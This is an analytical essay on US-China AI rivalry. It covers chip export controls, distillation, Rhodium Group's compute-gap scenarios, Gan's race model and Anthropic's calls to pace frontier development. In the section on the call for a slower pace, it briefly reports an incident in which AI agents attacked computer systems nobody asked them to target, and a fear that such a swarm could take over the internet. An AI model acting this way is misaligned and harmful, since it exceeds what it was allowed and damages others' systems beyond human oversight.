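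DeepSeek showed that a capable team could get close to the frontier with a modest training run on weakened chips. Its methods were real advances. For example, its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves much computation.

But DeepSeek-V3 cost roughly what the existing trend predicted for a model several months behind the leaders, as Amodei argued, so its cost is weak evidence of how much it costs to reach a given capability first. DeepSeek's efficiency also did little to close the gap in effective compute, because DeepSeek published its methods and American developers could apply them to many more chips.

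### What a follower saves by distillation

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, saves a developer much of the search for good answers. Without it, a model typically gets better at hard problems by making many attempts, which a program checks, and further training reinforces the few that succeed. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has to generate about 1,000 answers to get one worth learning from. A stronger model might give a good answer on the first try, using its owner's chips instead of the developer's.

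Distillation saves compute mostly in the later stages of training. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to three Chinese developers averaged 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. A company that distils therefore still has to pretrain its own model. If Mowshowitz is right that progress between 2023 and 2025 came mainly from the later stages, distillation was unusually valuable in those years. He finds that OpenAI's pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, and a rival would find those gains harder to copy from answers alone.

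On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic place restrictions on using it to build competing models. In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

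The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit Chinese companies' efficiency. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation as a shortcut to avoid building their own sources of training data. This statement supports the accusation but doesn't show how much distillation has helped the laboratories.

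The lag formula gives a rough estimate of the possible benefit. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a four-month lag corresponds to about a 2.9-fold gap in effective compute. Chinese developers with a seventh of the chips would then perform as if they had about a third. Distillation, clever engineering and concentrated use of chips would together be worth a factor of about 2.4, which is less than the normal yearly gain from better algorithms.

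The source of Chinese capability matters most if American developers slow down. A follower relying on its own chips and researchers would keep advancing, while one relying on distillation would stall once it caught up. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They give distillation particular attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to prevent.

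### Training, experiments and serving users

How a chip shortage affects a developer depends on what it needs the chips for. A final training run needs thousands of chips working closely together, but only for a few months. DeepSeek's record and the figures for Claude suggest that a company can usually find enough chips for a final run by delaying other work or renting chips abroad.

Serving users takes far more compute over a model's life than training does, but the chips need not be as good or be in one place. Chen Jing, an analyst whom Tao quotes, says that processors from Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, can already handle many of the tasks involved in serving users. A company short of chips still loses customers and revenue, and the shortage slows the spread of AI through the economy. A company can avoid part of the problem by releasing its model's weights, because other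 firms can then run the model on their own chips.

Compute scarcity limits experiments the most. Researchers test many ideas that fail for each one that ends up in a released model. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that only a minority of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. A company can't shift this work to its customers, and with fewer chips it has to test fewer ideas or test them on a smaller scale, where Davidson's scale-dependent methods may not show their benefits.

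Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that gives a sense of the cost:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A country with the same labour as the leader but a seventh of its research compute would improve its algorithms about 2.4 times more slowly. If the leader's algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year, the follower's would only about double. If both started with the same algorithms but a sevenfold gap in chips, and each country's physical compute grew fourfold a year, the follower's lag would grow from 7 months to 11 after one year and 15 after two. Chinese models have not fallen behind like this, so Chinese developers must either be getting many of their algorithms from elsewhere, through published papers, distillation or recruitment, or be getting much more out of each experiment.

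Compute could matter more as AI takes over research, because AI systems that do research also need chips. In the extreme case where AI did all the work and its labour rose in proportion to compute, the two exponents would add up to 1, and a country with a seventh of the chips would improve its algorithms at a seventh of the pace. Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago, according to an independent analysis by METR described in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more chips for experiments. On either account, a rival with few chips would find it hard to match this acceleration.

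## Whether denying chips holds a rival back

A chip shortage slows a developer's experiments, but export controls cause a shortage only if Chinese companies can't get enough chips in other ways. Since 2022 the United States has tightened its rules several times, usually after Nvidia designed a chip that complied with them or Chinese buyers found a way around them. It has also twice decided to allow sales of chips it had been withholding, while China has become less willing to buy.

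### The controls of 2022 to 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, covering chips, chipmaking machines and the help Americans could give Chinese factories (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Suppliers needed a licence to send equipment to any factory in China that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories. The machine controls took effect at once, the limits on American staff on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October.

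The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips that exchanged data more slowly. On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the data-exchange test, so those chips needed licences too. It also added a limit on performance density, which is roughly a chip's computing speed divided by its area. Without that limit, a designer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones that each needed no licence.

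BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) also describes two measures against evasion. Sellers now needed a licence to supply controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, which stopped Chinese firms from buying through foreign subsidiaries. Chip foundries had to watch for signs that a customer's design was a restricted chip. BIS also asked the public about the risks of cloud rental, three years before restricting it.

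On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List of foreign buyers that American suppliers need a licence to serve. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gives two aims: to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses, and to impair its attempt to build its own chip industry. The second aim is important to the argument over whether controls backfire, because restricting memory and machines limits what Chinese chipmakers can make for the extra customers that a ban on chips gives them.

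### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20. It has about a seventh of the computing speed of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip when the rule came out, but slightly faster memory. This makes it poor at training models but good at running them for users.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), the requirement depended on the speed of a chip's memory and connections, and the government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders that it might no longer be able to use. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restriction also covered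 AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

The US government changed its mind within months. In late July it began reviewing licence applications and approved sales to some Chinese customers, but Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August that it had not yet shipped any H20s under those licences. The administration had also announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds, but had not published a regulation to that effect by the time of the call, as Fortune (2025) noted.

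By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

In December 2025 Trump offered China the H200, a chip with more than six times the computing speed of the H20, on condition that the US government received 25% of the proceeds. BIS set the licence terms in January 2026. It would judge applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

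Few orders followed, as Bessent later complained. In its August and November forecasts, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China, according to Nvidia and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). By the end of November, Tao was describing a halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200.

Nvidia still sells to Chinese companies. Direct customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong bought $7.9 billion of its products in the three months to 26 July 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Nvidia (2026). But that total is a poor measure of how many AI chips reached China, because it includes graphics cards and other products, and the customers may ship what they buy to other countries.

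### Smuggling and rented chips

Smuggling restricted chips into China is illegal, but before November 2026 the industry understood the rules to generally allow renting them abroad.

In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is roughly four-fifths of the power that OpenAI's whole fleet drew at the end of 2025. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. The main reason for the gap is that China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

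Indirect trade is common and often innocent, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that need no licence, so Nanos and colleagues looked at prices. Servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers, and the price rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the suspicious trade was worth $11 billion or more for the year. The prices are good evidence that many of these servers contain AI chips, but weaker evidence of smuggling, because H200 sales were legal with a licence in 2026 and the statistics don't show which servers had one. Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip supply chain, and their total relies partly on private sources that outsiders can't check.

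Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, became the best-known case. American officials investigated whether it was supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and delayed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the list. House Democrats have asked for records of the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

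The case shows how difficult enforcement is. A company in Singapore that buys thousands of chips may use them there, rent them to Chinese developers or send them to China, and the export papers look the same whichever it later does. Enforcement therefore requires continued checks on where the chips are and who is using them.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released a rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the bureau normally writes its own rules. The rule restricts renting indirectly, by requiring a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip abroad if they know that it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or in another country under an American arms embargo.

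The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a legal measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with the same computing speed as the H100. Running at 40% of its peak speed, a cluster just under the limit would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

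Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how BIS tried to prevent evasion:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings.
- The rule applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, even if the chips have changed hands.
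- Building American chips into a foreign-made server doesn't exempt them, however small their share of its value.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies.

A Chinese company could still rent several hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres. That would work well enough for serving users but poorly for training a large model, so the rule would probably affect training and large experiments most.

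BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including its controls on exporting model weights.

Other provisions affect Chinese chip designers that use foreign foundries. Since 2025, foundries have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption for designers that BIS has not approved or authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. Chinese designers that lose access to TSMC have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited advanced capacity.

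Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the rule.

A large gap remains in the chip controls because Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues note. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 that would extend the controls to cloud access, but it has not become law.

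### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates how two opposite American policies would change the compute gap, which it defines as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including chips they rent abroad. In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress stop smuggling and remote access, and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions, depending on how fast China's own chip production grows.

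| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if Chinese output grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027, from 6x to 12x, close to the 11x Anthropic cites for stronger restrictions. But with effective compute growing 24-fold a year, a 12x gap means a lag of about nine months, only two months longer than the lag from a 7x gap. In 2030, if Chinese output grows slowly, the lag would be about 11 months under strict enforcement and six under the transactional policy. These figures leave out the cumulative effect of running fewer experiments, which would lengthen the lag.

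Chinese chip output matters more under strict enforcement because Chinese firms would have few other chips. Suppose that the United States has 100 units of compute in 2030 under either policy. Under the transactional policy, which lets Chinese firms use American chips too, they would have 20 units if Chinese output grows slowly and 33 if it grows fast. Under the strict policy, they would have 6 or 20. Fast growth adds 13 or 14 units in both cases, but that increases the total by about two-thirds under the transactional policy and more than triples it under the strict one.

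Reaching the fast version would be hard, because Huawei starts, on Epoch AI's estimate, from less than 4% of Nvidia's output. If Nvidia's output doubled every year, Huawei's would have to triple every year to reach 20% of it by 2030, and China's installed stock would take longer to catch up. (Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, would make this somewhat easier.)

General figures for Chinese chipmaking are a poor guide to whether this is happening. According to Tao, SMIC reported monthly capacity equivalent to about 1.12 million eight-inch wafers at the end of September 2026, about a tenth more than a year earlier. Most of that capacity makes older chips, and Xiang, the telecoms analyst, still considers the most advanced lithography machines a bottleneck. HBM is an even tighter limit, since CXMT has only begun to make it in quantity. The US government was considering further limits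 on memory and chipmaking equipment in late November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

Rhodium Group expects an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House keep Trump from committing to either. In that case the United States would give up some revenue and some of its lead, and Beijing would continue to pursue self-reliance anyway.

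### Does denial buy time or speed up China's chip industry?

People who favor strict controls argue that denying chips delays a rival when delay matters most. Rhodium Group attributes this view to Anthropic and many others who are hawkish on technology. They think AI may soon be able to build its successors without human help, and that the United States should use its compute lead in the months before that happens. They add that American developers can slow down for safety only if China does too. On this view, putting China a few more months behind in 2027 could be worth far more than several years of chip sales.

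According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia head Jensen Huang has long argued that controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the Chinese market. Rhodium Group describes the related view that selling chips gives Washington leverage by keeping China dependent on American compute. People who favor selling chips expect self-improving AI to be one more step in ordinary progress, so they see less reason to hurry.

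Nvidia would profit from the policy that Huang recommends, but lost sales to China cost it little income while chips are in short supply. Its revenue rose 103% to $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November, and it told investors in August that supply constraints were limiting it. The larger commercial risk is that Chinese developers will get used to Huawei's chips and software and won't return to Nvidia's.

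Even if Huang is completely right that denying China chips makes Chinese output grow fast and selling them keeps it slow, the gap in 2030 is 5x under either policy by Rhodium Group's figures. Denial would still produce a much larger gap in 2027. If Chinese output would grow at the same rate either way, denial also produces a larger gap in 2030. Nvidia's case therefore depends mostly on what happens after 2030, on the value of leverage in the meantime, or on denial speeding up Chinese production even more than in Rhodium Group's fast scenario.

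Denying chips to a rival may not speed up its own production much in the next year or two. If memory is the main limit on Huawei's output, as Epoch AI believes, more orders from companies that can't buy Nvidia chips won't produce more Huawei chips. They will give Huawei and its suppliers more money and confidence to invest, but that investment will take years to raise output. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Tao quotes, expects a long halt in H200 sales to speed up the shift to domestic chips. That shift would change who buys Huawei's chips before it increased the supply.

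The argument about leverage holds only if Beijing accepts dependence on American chips. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 within weeks of its return to the market, and few orders came for the H200. Huang can fairly reply that American policy caused this caution. Washington cut off the H20 in April and offered it again in July, so Beijing has good reason not to rely on the next chip. But if so, new sales may not undo the harm.

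The case for denial weakens after about 2027. It is much stronger for memory and chipmaking machines than for finished chips, because restricting machines slows the industry that Huang expects a chip ban to help.

### China's counter-denial

Denying a rival chips also invites retaliation. On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. The ministry borrowed the American practice of claiming authority over goods made abroad. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. The ministry would decide case by case on applications involving logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory with 256 or more layers, the machines that make them, and AI with potential military uses.

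Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff the next day. After he and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States in turn suspended a September rule that had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China kept its April 2025 licence requirement for seven rare earths.

Cutting off rare earths or oil has a faster effect than cutting off chips. A motor factory uses up its magnets and stops when the stock runs out. This helped China win a concession within weeks. China's hold on rare earths is also partly temporary, because other countries can build refineries, much as China can build chip factories.

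### Evidence that would separate the claims

The next two years should provide better evidence, because the new rule restricts remote access far more than any earlier one. If denial works, Chinese developers that relied on rented chips should fall behind both American developers and Chinese developers that already used domestic chips after the February deadline. The comparison between Chinese companies matters because the United States is also trying to stop distillation. Tao cites a CNBC report that the two measures together could widen the gap in model performance through 2027, and a wider gap alone wouldn't show which measure caused it.

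Huang's claim requires evidence that investment and output rose faster after a cut-off than existing plans implied, particularly for products that the United States had stopped selling. Growth at Huawei isn't enough, because Chinese officials have promoted domestic chips since long before the controls. If CXMT solves the memory problem on roughly the schedule it had before the latest rule, denial probably made little difference to China's self-reliance.

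The leverage claim would be easiest to check if Washington resumed H200 shipments. If Chinese companies ordered large numbers of H200s and cut their orders for Huawei's chips, that would show that sales can still keep China dependent. If they bought H200s and also took every chip Huawei could make, the sales would only have given them more compute.

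## Whether AI developers behave as race models predict

Most models of state rivalry treat a country as one player, but private companies build nearly all frontier AI models and decide how fast to train the next ones. An American developer's closest competitor is usually another American developer. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

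### How a contest between companies differs from one between states

Unlike two states in a prisoner's dilemma, American AI developers have a government that could enforce a pause, since Congress could bind them all with one law. Without such a law, companies can't easily bind each other, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

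A company also has less to lose by coming second than a state does. It usually keeps some customers, whereas a state that loses an arms race may fear for its independence. This ought to make racing less tempting for companies, but their owners can lose no more than they have invested, so most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Companies also compete for staff, and Amodei (2026) thinks this can push them towards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new employees who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". The standard race models have no such effect, because their players gain nothing from a good reputation.

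### Gan's model of three companies

The economist Li Gan models a commercial race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal companies each divide their compute between serving customers (*i*), capability research (*x*) and safety research (*s*):

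*i* + *x* + *s* = 1

Safety research gets a fixed 5% of each company's compute. Each company chooses *x* once, and customers get the rest. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the companies choose. Better models also speed up research, so by the end the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

The monthly risk of a catastrophe, which Gan calls the hazard, is

λ = (*h* + *kv*)*e*^(−*S*)

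where *h* is the danger of having a model of the current capability in use, *v* is the speed of progress, *k* is the danger that each step of progress adds, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64%. Going slower means that companies know more when they reach each dangerous level, but also that they spend longer there.

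A catastrophe at any of the three companies ruins them all. If no catastrophe happens, one company wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. Arriving early helps but doesn't guarantee the prize, and a company that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning it.

Waiting one more month lowers a racing company's expected payoff by about 2.75%. Of this, 0.25% comes from getting the money later and 2.5% from a smaller chance of winning the prize. But a company that waits alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three companies would remove by waiting together. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three would lower the total hazard over the whole period by at least 0.083 (three times 2.75%). Under a common rule, all three wait together and no company's chance of winning changes, so a reduction of 0.0025 is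 enough, a threshold 33 times lower.

| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

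The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the value of a head start so that racing companies would choose to spend 50% of their compute on research. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule would help if those inputs were right, but it can't show how fast companies will race or how dangerous that would be. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, an improvement of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of a head start would make companies choose to spend 50% of their compute on research.

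The 69-month figure is also somewhat doubtful. Spending 0.06% of compute on research nearly halts it, which the model allows because it assumes compute keeps doubling anyway. Real companies buy chips with revenue and investors' money, and they would probably lose both if their AI models stopped improving.

How much of the danger Gan attributes to the reward for speed depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the reward first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each company count the whole hazard from its own research, removing the reward then closes only 39% of the gap. The two forces multiply each other, so neither alone produces a race this fast.

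### More companies, hidden progress and open publication

With two companies instead of three, each devotes 11% of its compute to research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, the figures are 95% and 81%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), whose work Gan cites, also find that fragmentation favours speed, but they divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, whereas Gan gives each new company its own full set of chips. In both models, an extra competitor has a drawback that competition policy, which usually tries to keep a few companies from controlling an industry, doesn't normally consider.

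Secrecy also makes a slower pace harder to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's game, and the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They would help because they could confirm that a company was keeping a promise without revealing its methods to competitors.

Gan finds that companies would also slow to the pace a common rule would set if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private. Foreign rivals can read what they publish, so a government that wanted to preserve a lead over China could hardly encourage full publication.

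### The call for a slower pace

Anthropic began calling for a slowdown before Amodei's essays. On 4 June 2026, two of its executives, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argued for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow frontier model development, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. More than 1,100 AI workers later signed a letter asking the US government to help pace development, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief.

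Amodei gave two reasons in his first essay, published on 12 September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

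Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed support within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. A prisoner's dilemma would predict quick support from competitors, because a company in that position won't slow down alone but would gain from a rule that bound everyone. Companies also give up nothing by supporting a rule that doesn't yet exist, so the endorsements are weak evidence that these companies would accept one.

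### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and poor alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. It also sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

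In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as before. The accord's audits could still reduce danger by improving safety work, though companies would offset part of the gain by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe at the old speed would fall from 75% to 63%. Racing companies would then raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which would leave the chance of catastrophe at 66%.

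In Gan's model, if every company raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54% in a race and to 4.1% under a common rule. But the racing companies put the other 75% into research and leave none for customers, which no real company could afford. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much of a safety improvement racing companies would undo.

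### What Anthropic did on its own

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and a power to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one.

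Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. According to Parekh, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

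Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pretraining delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because releasing a product six weeks late can lose a company a lot of business without much affecting when dangerous AI arrives.

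Lifland expects more from waiting periods. These are his median estimates, which he calls highly uncertain:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which supplied Gan's main inputs, so his estimates are not an independent check on Gan's.

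The simplest race models predict that a company would not take these steps. Anthropic accepted some disadvantage without any promise from its competitors, which counts against those models. The disadvantage was small, however, and Anthropic was still improving its AI models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, so investors did not seem alarmed. One day's trading is poor evidence that restraint is profitable, but it doesn't suggest that investors punish every company that slows down.

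Whether competitors will follow matters more. In Gan's model, if one company slows down slightly, the other two keep the same speed. Even if one company nearly stopped its research, the others would cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the industry would get 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. Amodei's "race to the top" implies that competitors would respond more strongly. His view would gain support if OpenAI or Google adopted a waiting period without a law requiring it. If Anthropic extended its delay beyond January while competitors released better models, it would be much harder to describe Anthropic as simply racing.

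### China as an argument

Companies use rivalry with China to support different policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei cites it as a reason not to pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic also uses it to argue for export controls. The company's Chhabra told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes another essay, in which Amodei proposed that democracies share supply chains and deny them to adversaries.

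Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). This can support both lighter rules at home, to speed up innovation, and tighter controls abroad, to slow rivals. Huang uses China to argue against the controls, saying they encourage Chinese self-reliance.

These positions mostly match the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia gains when more people buy chips, including buyers in China and people who run free models on their own machines. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it gains from having fewer competitors for scarce chips and loses customers to free alternatives. The two companies also split over an open letter, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, that urged the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. The AI Daily Brief reports that nearly every major technology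 company signed it, including OpenAI after a short delay, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI fits the pattern less well, since it backed both this letter and the workers' call for a slower pace.

Rendall and colleagues say that the narrative of a race already under way has taken hold in the United States. They cite, among other works, "When the chips are down", an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues whose subtitle calls technology actors "power brokers in the US-China 'AI Race'". But the US government doesn't always do what companies want. It offered China the H200 against Anthropic's advice, and in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its own models.

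The China argument also leaves out much of the pressure on these companies. A developer 6 to 12 months ahead of its Chinese competitors could give up six weeks fairly easily. Six weeks matters more to Anthropic because OpenAI and Google are either closer behind it or ahead of it. A federal law could relieve this domestic pressure without an agreement with Beijing.

### Self-serving, or a gift to China?

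Some critics think Anthropic is asking for rules that suit it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, and objects that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. He also doubts that evaluators embedded in a company would stay independent. He argues that bank supervisors have power because the government requires them, whereas evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill and earn a fraction of what its staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares this to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June appeal came days after it had reportedly filed to go public.

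A rule that ends a prisoner's dilemma benefits everyone it binds, including whoever proposes it, so it is not a strong objection that Anthropic would gain. Karpf's objection about evaluators is stronger. The second essay partly answers it by proposing a law that would require evaluators and let the government block dangerous models, but the law would still have to specify who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them.

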